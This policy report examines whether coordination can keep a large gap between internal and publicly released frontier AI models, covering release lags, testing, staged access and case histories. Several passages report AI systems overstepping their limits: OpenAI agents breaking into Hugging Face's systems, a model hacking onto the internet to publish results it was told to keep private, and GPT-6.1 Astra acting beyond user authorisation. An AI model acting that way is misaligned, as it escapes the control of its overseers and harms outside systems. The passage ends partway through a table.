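# Whether international coordination can keep a large gap between released and internal frontier AI models

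## What the gap is and how it can be counted

On 24 February 2026 the American AI company Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model on 7 April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical document published that day, says the company decided against making the model generally available, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About fifty outside organisations could use it for defensive security work, while everyone else kept using weaker models.

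Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, now often have stronger models than the ones they sell. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Companies might do this by choice or because governments require it. This report examines whether several companies or states could keep the gap between private and public AI large by agreement. No international agreement has yet set out to do this, so the evidence is indirect. It is also easy to misread, because people use "the gap" to mean at least three different quantities that can move in opposite directions.

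### Internal, limited and public

*Internal deployment* is the use of a model by its developer's staff and systems before or without release, including for research on the next model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and several later writers use this definition. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects that "exclusively" leaves out models that outsiders can also use but that do privileged work inside the company, such as writing research code or generating training data. This is a good objection when deciding which systems need oversight, but it matters much less when measuring a lead, because a model that anyone can buy gives its developer at most a small lead, through cheaper and freer use.

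*Limited release* means access for selected outside partners only, and it does not count as public release. The line between limited release and internal use is somewhat unclear, because *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) cites one definition under which a model stays "internal" even when a few outside experts have access.

*Public release* means that more or less anyone who pays or signs up can use the model. The model usually stays on the company's servers and customers send it requests, so the company can withdraw it later. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download and run, and cannot take them back.

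The start of the period in which Anthropic held Mythos Preview back is fairly clear, because Anthropic opened the first early version for widespread internal use on 24 February, after a 24-hour review. The end depends on what the count is meant to measure.

| What ends the count | Date | Time since 24 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First partners get access | some weeks before 7 April | a few weeks |
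| Anthropic announces the model | 7 April | six weeks |
| A successor, Claude Fable 5, reaches the public | 9 June | three and a half months |
| Mythos Preview itself reaches the public | not by September | over six months, still running |

The top row comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the partner programme, which says many partners had been using the model "for several weeks". The third row treats a successor as a substitute. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model, and mythos.one, a site that tracks these models, dates their release to 9 June. For the next version of the pair, mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes a public configuration that declines high-risk cybersecurity requests or passes them to other Claude models, and a restricted one that relaxes those safeguards for vetted organisations.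 The same page still lists Mythos Preview as open to Glasswing partners only. A reader could therefore reasonably count the gap as ending in June for general ability, but not for hacking tools.

People who write about the case count the gap differently. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay against release delays, counts Mythos as held back for "4 months and counting" after Fable 5 had already come out. The strict reading counts from a model's first internal deployment to that same model's public release, so nobody has to judge whether another model is a fair replacement for it. However, some models never get an end date under this reading.

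The start of the gap can also be hard to date. Developers save successive snapshots of a model during training, and the version that staff first use may be weaker than the one customers eventually get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a related problem in the law, where the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is unclear enough that systems already in use inside a company can escape regulation.

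### Three quantities

A model's *release lag* is the number of months from its first internal deployment to its public release.

The *capability gap* on a given date is the difference in ability between the best internal model and the best publicly available model from any developer, measured in points on a trusted test or index. Because the public model can come from any developer, a company can lose its lead over the public without releasing anything, if a rival releases a good enough model.

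The *follower lag* only makes sense once there is an agreement with an inside and an outside. It is the time by which the best developer outside trails the best internal model of those inside. To count it on a date *t*, take the outsider's best model on that date, look up the earliest date *T* on which an insider had a model at least as capable in internal use, and subtract:

follower lag = *t* − *T*

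An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A company called Alder has agreed with several others to hold back strong models, and none of its partners has a better model than Alder's. Cedar is outside the agreement.

- 1 January: Alder begins to use model A internally. A scores 100 on some shared test.
- 1 April: Alder releases A to the public.
- 1 June: Alder begins to use model B internally. B scores 115, and Alder holds it back.
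- 1 August: Cedar finishes model C and releases it the same day. C scores 100.
- 1 November: Cedar finishes and releases model D, which scores 118. Alder has trained nothing stronger than B.

On 1 August, A's release lag is final at three months, while B's is two months and still growing. The capability gap is 15 points. The follower lag is seven months, because Cedar has only just reached the level Alder had internally on 1 January.

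By 1 November the best public model is Cedar's D, which is three points above anything Alder has, so the capability gap and the follower lag have both disappeared. B's release lag has meanwhile grown to five months, and someone watching only that measure would wrongly conclude that the lead was widening. Alder has held back throughout, but its restraint no longer keeps any capability from the public.

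### What the published measurements count

Nobody outside the companies can fill in such a timeline with real numbers, because most internal models have no public scores. There are estimates of a related gap, the one between the best closed models on sale and the best open-weight models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* puts the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at four months, or 8 ECI points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. The same number of points can correspond to different lengths of time. OpenAI took eight and a half months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, a gain of roughly 8 points in Epoch AI's table.

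yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses the same subtraction as above, with public release dates in place of internal ones, on a different index. In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model on sale at that moment scored 60. A reader who hears only "3.4 months" could easily miss those nine points.

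The measured gap depends at least as much on the choice of test as on the choice of unit. *How far behind are open models?*, the 17-benchmark comparison, finds open models four to six months behind on benchmarks whose questions are public and eight to ten months behind on private ones. One plausible reason is that developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to public questions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity alone.

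All of these figures count from the closed model's public release, so they leave out the time the model spent in internal use. In the invented example, Cedar matched A four months after A's public release but seven months after Alder began using it, and the three-month difference is A's release lag. Epoch AI notes that its own estimate probably understates the true gap whenever closed companies have stronger unreleased models. The figures can also overstate the gap, because followers may hold back stronger models too.

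### Training, compute and distillation

How fast a follower catches up depends on what it takes to make a model, or to copy one.

In pretraining, a large computer adjusts a model's parameters until the model predicts text well across an enormous body of data. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor, and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that results. Post-training then turns the predictor into something usable, such as an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests.

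*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run a model. Training compute is often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs. Lawmakers favour this measure because they can estimate it before a model exists. *Beware delaying public deployment* says that the EU's AI Act by default treats models above 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and that California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26 FLOP.

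Compute is only a rough guide to ability, though, and it becomes less reliable over time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and gives it an ECI score of 126. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over a quarter as much, and scores 148. The European default threshold would cover GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, the stronger model. Any agreement that caps compute has to account for better methods, which keep raising the ability a model can reach with a fixed amount of compute.

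Compute also matters after training. A model given more computing time per question often answers better, as Charnock and colleagues note in arguing that companies should disclose how much computing time they devote to internal models. A company can therefore get more out of a model than its customers do, even when both use the same weights.

*Distillation* is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and rivals can distill those models too by collecting answers from a public service. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep their large base models unreleased, because serving them is uneconomical and invites distillation by rivals, and to sell smaller models distilled from them instead. A release hold delays the public's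 access, and it also slows followers to the extent that they rely on distillation, but it does not slow followers who train from scratch.

### Who coordinates, and at what point

People who want a large gap mostly want trusted defenders to have the strongest tools first. This was Anthropic's stated purpose with Mythos Preview, and Willison, who was not among the partners, accepted it as a reasonable trade-off in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*. *Beware delaying public deployment* describes the fear of people who want a small gap, which is that a few insiders will use hidden models to build still stronger ones while the rest of society can neither understand what is happening nor react to it.

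"Coordination" can mean an agreement among companies, a halt ordered by a single government, or a treaty between states. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki's proposal for an agreement among companies, in which developers would commit to "common limits" that they would not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The United States ordered a halt when it used export controls to delay Claude Fable. Such an order is not international, but it can bind several of the leading developers at once. A gap can also open without any coordination. Anthropic decided on its own to withhold Mythos Preview, and the model's system card says that Anthropic's safety policy did not require this.

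Whoever does the coordinating, the rule has to act somewhere, and there are three places where it can.

International coordination can restrict release through a *release hold*, which keeps a finished model from the public while internal use may continue. The best internal model remains as capable as before, and stronger ones may follow.

Coordination can also limit development. A *development limit* slows or stops the training of stronger models, for example through a cap on training compute, and so slows or stops the rise in internal capability. News reports tend to call both development limits and release limits a "pause", though their first effects on the capability gap are nearly opposite.

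It can also act on internal use, by restricting what a company may do with a model it already has, or at least by requiring the company to account for that use. SB 53 applies to two of the three points, release and internal use. It requires large developers to publish a risk report before releasing a frontier model, and to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

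METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, explains in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* why the stage at which a model is restricted matters for safety as well as for counting. Taking a model off the market ends the risk from outside users, and stopping internal use ends the risk from that use. Training is harder to reverse because once the weights exist, somebody can steal them, even if the company never runs the model again.

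## How a model comes to be used inside a company before its release

Pretraining produces a model that predicts text well but does little that a customer would pay for. Before a public launch, the company has to post-train the model, test it and let outsiders do the same, build safeguards, secure the weights, find chips to run it on and decide who may use it. Because staff start using the model near the beginning of this process and customers get it at the end, there would be some release lag even if nobody wanted one.

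Most of what outsiders know about these steps comes from the companies' own system cards, safety frameworks and launch posts. These documents are fairly good evidence of which steps exist and in what order, but they seldom include how long a step took or which step delayed a release.

### Getting a model into the hands of staff

Post-training produces usable snapshots before the final model, and staff first get one of the early snapshots. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful only" version without safeguards, so testers can see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

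Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's *alignment*, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The company held this review, its first of the kind, because it worried that the model could damage its own systems. In *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card, hugobowne counts about twelve assessments that staff ran in parallel that day. They found no coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic saw the most worrying behaviour only later, while monitoring internal use. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), links the late discovery to the kind of behaviour involved, which arises in long tasks on networked systems and is hard to provoke in a short test. Internal use is therefore partly a test, and a careful company has a safety reason to let staff use a model for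 a while before customers do.

OpenAI adopted stricter checks on internal use in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three stages: alignment evaluations that can block a model from internal use, a period of restricted deployment, and then wider availability to staff as a coding agent. OpenAI also encrypted Astra's saved snapshots and tightened access to them to secure the weights, and it paused any work that didn't yet comply.

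OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy post from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. During research, the model stays in a sealed environment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, says that once the model enters internal deployment, staff may connect it to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and other internal infrastructure. The model then becomes much more useful to the company, and also riskier.

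Some checks now come even earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from rewards. IT之家 reports that OpenAI admits such measures slow its releases. But a check before internal deployment delays both internal use and release, so it needn't lengthen the lag between them.

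### Tests and outside testers

Capability testing starts before training has finished. Anthropic ran its automated tests for chemical and biological risk on several snapshots of Mythos Preview and reported the highest score that any of them reached. It ran the slower tests on a single earlier snapshot. The slower tests were red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model, and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Anthropic then compared automated scores across snapshots and concluded that the earlier snapshot had about the same risk-relevant capabilities as the version it gave to partners. This saves time, but the results of the slowest tests, which are also the most realistic, apply to the final model only by inference.

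Outside testers usually get a pre-release snapshot in the same period. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the access times that companies and testers have disclosed. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong.

| Model and launch | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
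| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks of work, with first access four weeks before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
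| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 could have met that standard, and only if METR kept its access until launch day. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first snapshot of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

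Outside testing therefore delays a release by weeks at most, and may not delay it at all where it overlaps with tests that the company is running anyway. If an agreement made the 20-day figure binding, and companies did not bring testers in sooner, a launch like that of Opus 4.6 would be delayed by a little over three weeks.

Since November 2026 OpenAI has also had testers working inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, with access to some unreleased models and training snapshots. They study training and internal use, so their work doesn't have to fit into the last days before a launch and needn't delay one. The arrangement falls short of the "employee-like access" that chief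 executive Sam Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's Slack and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

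### Safeguards, chips and approval

A company has to build filters and monitoring for a model before releasing it to customers. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, says the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. This requirement mainly delays release. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI also has to reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, which can slow internal work too.

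Companies develop some of these safeguards while using a model internally. OpenAI based its monitoring of Astra's customers on the system that already monitored its own staff's use of the model. Anthropic chose to study Mythos Preview, which it had withheld, while developing safeguards for the next generation, so it could release the safeguards with a successor and never had to release Mythos Preview itself.

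R&D World, a trade magazine, argues that a shortage of computing capacity probably also helped to keep Mythos Preview from general sale. In the weeks before the announcement, OpenAI had shut down its video service Sora, saying that it needed the chips for coding, business customers and an unreleased model, and Anthropic had stopped letting customers use their subscriptions to run outside agent software. Anthropic's consumer site had been down for about 27 hours over the previous 90 days, an uptime of 98.73%. These events are consistent with a shortage of capacity, but the link to Mythos Preview is the magazine's inference. Anthropic's stated reason was the model's hacking ability.

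Once the evidence has been collected, the company decides whether to approve the model. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how the new model changes the company's published risk assessment. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders, who are also responsible for its revenue, make the final decision to accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees that decision. The framework that describes this process dates from April 2025, but OpenAI says in its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* that it will keep using both.

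Once a company starts using a model internally, further post-training, the company's own tests, outside tests, work on safeguards and the search for chips can all overlap. Final approval has to wait for test results, and release to customers has to wait for approval. The lag therefore depends on the slowest of the overlapping steps rather than their combined length. Mythos Preview reached its first partners within about six weeks of its first internal use, and most of its testing took place in that time. Procedure alone seems unlikely to delay a model's release by many months.

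### Staged access

The last step is the launch, which for years after ChatGPT appeared meant opening a model to everyone (Xataka, 2026). In 2026, companies began launching their strongest models in stages, first to users they trust and perhaps later to everyone else.

The stages can be very short. OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations on launch day and promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days, according to Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026). The delay was meant to let businesses fix their vulnerabilities first, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Google first released Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity workers and said subscribers would follow after more safety tests. Mythos Preview stopped at the partner stage.

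OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes the same argument for giving defenders access first that Anthropic made for Mythos Preview. It calls the time before comparable attack capabilities become widely available a "defender's window". The argument supports a delay only long enough for defenders to repair their software, and the window closes anyway once another developer releases an equally capable model. Xataka raises the separate problem that outsiders can hardly check a model they cannot use. Nearly all the published results for Argon came from Google.

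### Five sources of unequal access

A company's staff can have a large advantage over outsiders even after a model's release. *Model access for third-parties*, a post from about late June 2026, is mostly about safety researchers and auditors outside the companies, but the five mechanisms it lists apply to the public too. They appear here in order of how severe the writer expects them to be.

- Non-release. The company never offers the model outside, or offers it only to a few partners. Mythos Preview is the obvious example.
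- Deployment lag. The company releases the model eventually, but staff have it first. METR had a snapshot of GPT-5 four weeks before customers could use the model, so OpenAI must have had a working version for at least that long.
- Safeguards. Outsiders get the model with refusals and filters that may not bind staff. Fable 5.1, the public configuration of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, has extra safeguards for biology, cybersecurity and AI research.
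- Cost and rate limits. Astra costs $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). An outside team whose agents write a billion tokens a month would pay $50,000 for the output alone. OpenAI's own researchers need only the chips.
- Elicitation, which means getting the most out of a model, for example by fine-tuning it on one's own tasks. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, mention "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on its own proprietary data and keeps for its engineers.

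The writer guessed that safeguards weren't yet hindering outside researchers. Readers disagreed in the comments, where one reported that cybersecurity safeguards had become a huge issue for research on controlling AI systems, and another that Apollo Research had no access to Fable without its strict filters on AI research. METR did get a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions, but for a pre-release evaluation rather than for its own research.

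Release lag measures only non-release and deployment lag. A model sold with heavy filters counts as released, even though staff may still be able to do things with it that customers can't. An agreement that measured compliance by release dates would not account for this gap.

The writer expects public models to trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and worries that even a constant lag would matter more as AI speeds up AI research. In the post's example, which uses numbers from a forecasting model, AI speeds up software research in June 2028 by a factor of 2.8 for insiders and perhaps 2 for outsiders whose models are three months older. By February 2029 the factors are 84 and 9. The lag is still three months, but the insiders' advantage has grown from 1.4 times to about nine times. This depends on progress continuing to accelerate, and the writer thinks the numbers overstate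 the effect for outsiders, who mostly work on things that AI speeds up less than software.

### Reasons to keep a model, and reasons to sell it

Companies may hold a model back for commercial reasons as well as for safety. An early case was Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic had promised for 2024 and then didn't release. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported that December in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, the model worked well, but Anthropic used it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to grade Sonnet's answers during training. At the time, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous large model, $15 for the mid-sized one and $4 for the small one, largely because big models cost more to run. If a company can transfer most of a large model's ability to one that sells for a fifth of the price, it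 has little reason to sell the large one.

Bloomberg had reported a less flattering explanation, that results were disappointing. Understanding AI says both accounts are probably true, because a company with a dramatically better model would sell it at whatever price covered the cost, much as OpenAI had begun charging $200 a month for its best reasoning model. That argument was reasonable in 2024 but looks weaker since Mythos Preview, which was dramatically better than its predecessor by Anthropic's measurements and still didn't go on general sale.

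Distillation by rivals is another reason to keep a model internal. Xataka reports that OpenAI broke up a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which it attributed in part to people linked to Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. Delaney and Acharya add that a model able to do AI research would speed up competitors' research as well as its owner's, so the owner has good reason to withhold it, and more reason as it improves. This is analysts' reasoning rather than announced company policy, but it suggests that the incentive to withhold will grow with capability, whatever happens to safety rules.

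Companies also need money, which gives them a reason to release their strongest models. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, one reader asked how AI companies could keep their revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. The writer answered that they might rely for a while on wider adoption of existing models, show investors the strongest ones in private, take government money or find other things to sell. Still, the writer put the chance that the then-current generation would be the last on general sale at only about 10%. Mills describes a version of selling other things that some see as a solution, in which companies keep the strongest models internal and offer outsiders products for business, science or mathematics.

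A rival's launch also leads companies to release models sooner. Semafor presented Astra as an attempt to regain the initiative from Anthropic, and OpenAI priced it the same as Fable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that pausing training had hurt its competitive position, and that it made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards.

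Many of the employees in Mills's November 2026 reporting doubted that the newest internal models were safe to release. Some thought companies should stop training new ones, and some feared that executives would put profit first. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

Neither company stopped selling new models, however. In the same month OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) distinguishes from the unreleased systems that worried the staff. Customers compare a company's product with what they can buy elsewhere, so a company can satisfy them with a model slightly better than its rivals' public ones while the gap between that model and its best internal one grows.

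### Which causes an agreement could reach

An agreement could most easily change the steps that are rules or decisions. It could lengthen outside testing, raise the standard for safeguards, require a period of limited release, or forbid general release above some level of ability. These measures all apply after internal use has begun, so they would tend to lengthen the release lag. An agreement could just as easily require checks before internal use, but those would delay insiders too. Signatories could also decide how unequal access should be while a model is held back, for example by giving auditors the unfiltered model and enough computing time to use it.

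An agreement on release would have much less effect on the business reasons for keeping a model internal. Large models would still be expensive to run, chips would still be scarce, and companies would still benefit from distilling large models into small ones and using their best model for their own research. These conditions can keep models internal without any agreement, and they can also weaken without one if chips become plentiful or someone finds a cheaper way to run large models. Training time also depends mostly on technical factors, unless the agreement limits development as well as release.

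Coordination could affect competitive pressure more than any other cause, but only among the developers that take part. According to InfoCom, OpenAI argues that common standards would end the disadvantage that more cautious companies face. If every leading developer held back models above the same level, none would lose customers to another for doing so. But they would all still need revenue, and a capable developer outside the agreement could take their customers by releasing a model above that level.

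## How long companies have held models back

Testing and approval usually take weeks, so a model that stays inside a company for many months is probably there for some other reason. It is hard to find out how often this happens because companies advertise release dates but rarely mention when staff began using a model. Mythos Preview is an exception. For most other models, the best available estimate of when internal use began is the date of some nearby event, such as the end of pretraining, a press report or an accident, and it can be wrong by months.

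### From GPT-4 to the quick launches of 2025

In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi names GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in 2019, as the only model before Mythos Preview that a developer at first kept from the public entirely. OpenAI held it back because it didn't know how easily generated text would affect the systems people rely on. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, though thezvi thinks the worry was reasonable at the time.

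GPT-4 seems to have taken longer to release than its successors. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders say OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before its March 2023 release, or around August 2022. A freshly pretrained model isn't much use to most staff, so they probably had a useful version for somewhat less than seven months before the release.

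The same post gives ten months for o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and a system called "Q*" had existed since at least November 2023. But Q* may have been an early and much weaker version of the idea, so the ten months measure how long OpenAI kept a method secret, and only roughly how long it held back a finished model.

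Claude 3.5 Opus, which by SemiAnalysis's account Anthropic had trained by December 2024, has no release date at all.

After that, releases seem to have become faster. Buck and Anders write that companies now release models fairly soon after finishing training and evaluations, and they think competition is the main cause. OpenAI's lead was large when ChatGPT appeared but has since shrunk, and they doubt that the company can still hold back a leading model for seven months. Buck guesses that all the private information an employee gets is now worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the company staff he asked gave a similar median. That guess also covers safety methods and how far particular colleagues can be trusted, so it isn't an estimate of release lag. But it would be surprisingly low if companies routinely held back much stronger models for half a year.

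There is little dated evidence for the claim that lags were short in 2025. The testing times that miclchen collected for that year's models give only minimum lags, four weeks for GPT-5 and less for the others. These are compatible with quick releases, but also with OpenAI's staff having used GPT-5 since the spring. The claim therefore rests mostly on the judgement of well-connected people such as Buck.

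### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

Mythos Preview has the best-documented history of any withheld model. A leak made its existence public on 26 March, thirty days after staff got the model. Anthropic seems to have decided on restricted access early. Fortune (2026) quoted a draft announcement in which Anthropic planned to give organisations "early access" so that they could strengthen their software first. The phrase suggests that Anthropic may still have expected to release the same model more widely later.

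With the official announcement on 7 April, Anthropic published its first system card for a model it wasn't selling. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to the first group of about fifty, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

On 28 May Anthropic changed course. It told customers that it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and would release similarly capable models to everyone within weeks, as Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed twelve days later, on 9 June. It is unclear when staff began using the weights that the two models share.

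The public got only Fable 5, without Mythos-level help in hacking. When its filters detect a risky cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Five months later, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) described the same arrangement for Fable 5.2. A Fable customer who asked for help with an exploit in November 2026 would still have got an answer, at best, from a model released in May. The filters became more precise, and Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1.

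American export controls interrupted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks in June. Anthropic released version 5.1 on 1 September. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) dates the release of version 5.2 to 9 November and describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer had Fable 5.2 build a prototype operating system, with agents working around the clock for eight days. Internal use must therefore have begun at least eight days before the launch, and probably well before that, since METR, the UK AI Security Institute and another outside group had also tested the model before the launch. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, says selected partners had also had preview access for some time, though this is thin evidence.

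Access to restricted models has widened considerably since April. At first Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to partners who maintain important software. By November any security team or life-science researcher could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme, and business customers could use it without verification inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. This is still limited release, because most people can't send Mythos 5.2 whatever requests they like. But an agreement that distinguished only between "public" and "not public" would treat a model with fifty approved users the same as one that thousands of companies can use indirectly.

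Mythos Preview itself never went on general sale. By 17 November, the date of the latest copy of Anthropic's product page, its release lag had reached almost nine months.

### Models that outsiders learned about by other routes

Mythos Preview had something like a launch, but the public learned of other unreleased models only because a company described them in a safety report or something went wrong.

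On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that mentioned two unreleased models. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Model 1 was roughly as capable as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic didn't expect to use it widely even internally. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic's report describes the situation on 15 July, so Model 2 was in internal use by then.

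Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic staff used Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it, and told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it never means to sell. Even if Model 2 began as an experiment, it should count as withheld, because a company that relies on a model for its daily work has deployed it internally. thezvi suggests that Model 2 might be specialised for internal tasks, or that Anthropic might consider it too dangerous to release or too helpful to competitors, but no public information shows which explanation is right.

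Nine days after the report's coverage date, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. By Anthropic's description, Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it already sold. Someone who followed only the company's launches that July would have seen a steady supply of new models and would have had no reason to suspect that Model 2 existed.

OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model made the news in May 2026 for its results. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn the model from internal use over safety concerns, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. In one of the incidents, the model had been told to keep its benchmark results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Transformer reports that this happened at least ten weeks before the disclosure, so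 the model was in use by about 11 May. OpenAI let staff use the model again after improving its safeguards.

If OpenAI has kept this model internal, its lag passed six months in November. But OpenAI could have released a later version under another name, which would make the lag shorter. Only the ten weeks between the incident and the disclosure are reasonably certain.

A company can also withhold a model from its own staff. In a letter to Anthropic, the American congressman Greg Casar mentions that OpenAI quarantined the internal research model at the centre of the Hugging Face break-in. The release lag keeps growing during a quarantine, but the company gets no benefit from the model, so those months shouldn't count when judging who is ahead.

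### Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and Argon

A company can still quickly release a model that worries it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios, OpenAI was slowing the release by 14 August because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. The staged launch began on 3 September, so OpenAI held the model back for at least 20 days. The lag was presumably longer, because OpenAI must have had a working model for a while before it could assess those abilities.

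OpenAI had planned to present the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, at its developer conference, but cancelled the presentation the day before. Xataka reports that the model had failed alignment tests. It continued tasks beyond what the user had authorised, using outside tools and services. OpenAI dropped it as a product for the time being but kept it as a line of research.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of what the model did on its own, whereas Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, which it described as its best-aligned model to date, because of what people might do with it. A model that acts as GPT-6.1 Astra did is also a risk to its developer's own systems, which is a reason to limit internal use as well as release. According to Exame, OpenAI released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, less than two months after the cancellation.

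Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first only for selected cybersecurity workers. Access was still restricted in early October, when Xataka described the policy, but it is unclear when Google began holding the model back. In November, Anthropic compared its models with a different Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which is weak evidence that Argon was still restricted.

### The lags side by side

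For models that the public still can't use, the lags below run to 17 November 2026.

| Model | First known internal use, or nearest event | Announced | Limited release | Public release | Release lag | Source | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | pretraining ends, about August 2022 | March 2023 | – | March 2023 | about 7 months | Buck and Anders | start approximate, probably too early |
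| o1 | "Q*" exists by November 2023 | September 2024 | – | September 2024 | about 10 months | Buck and Anders | start may belong to a weaker forerunner |
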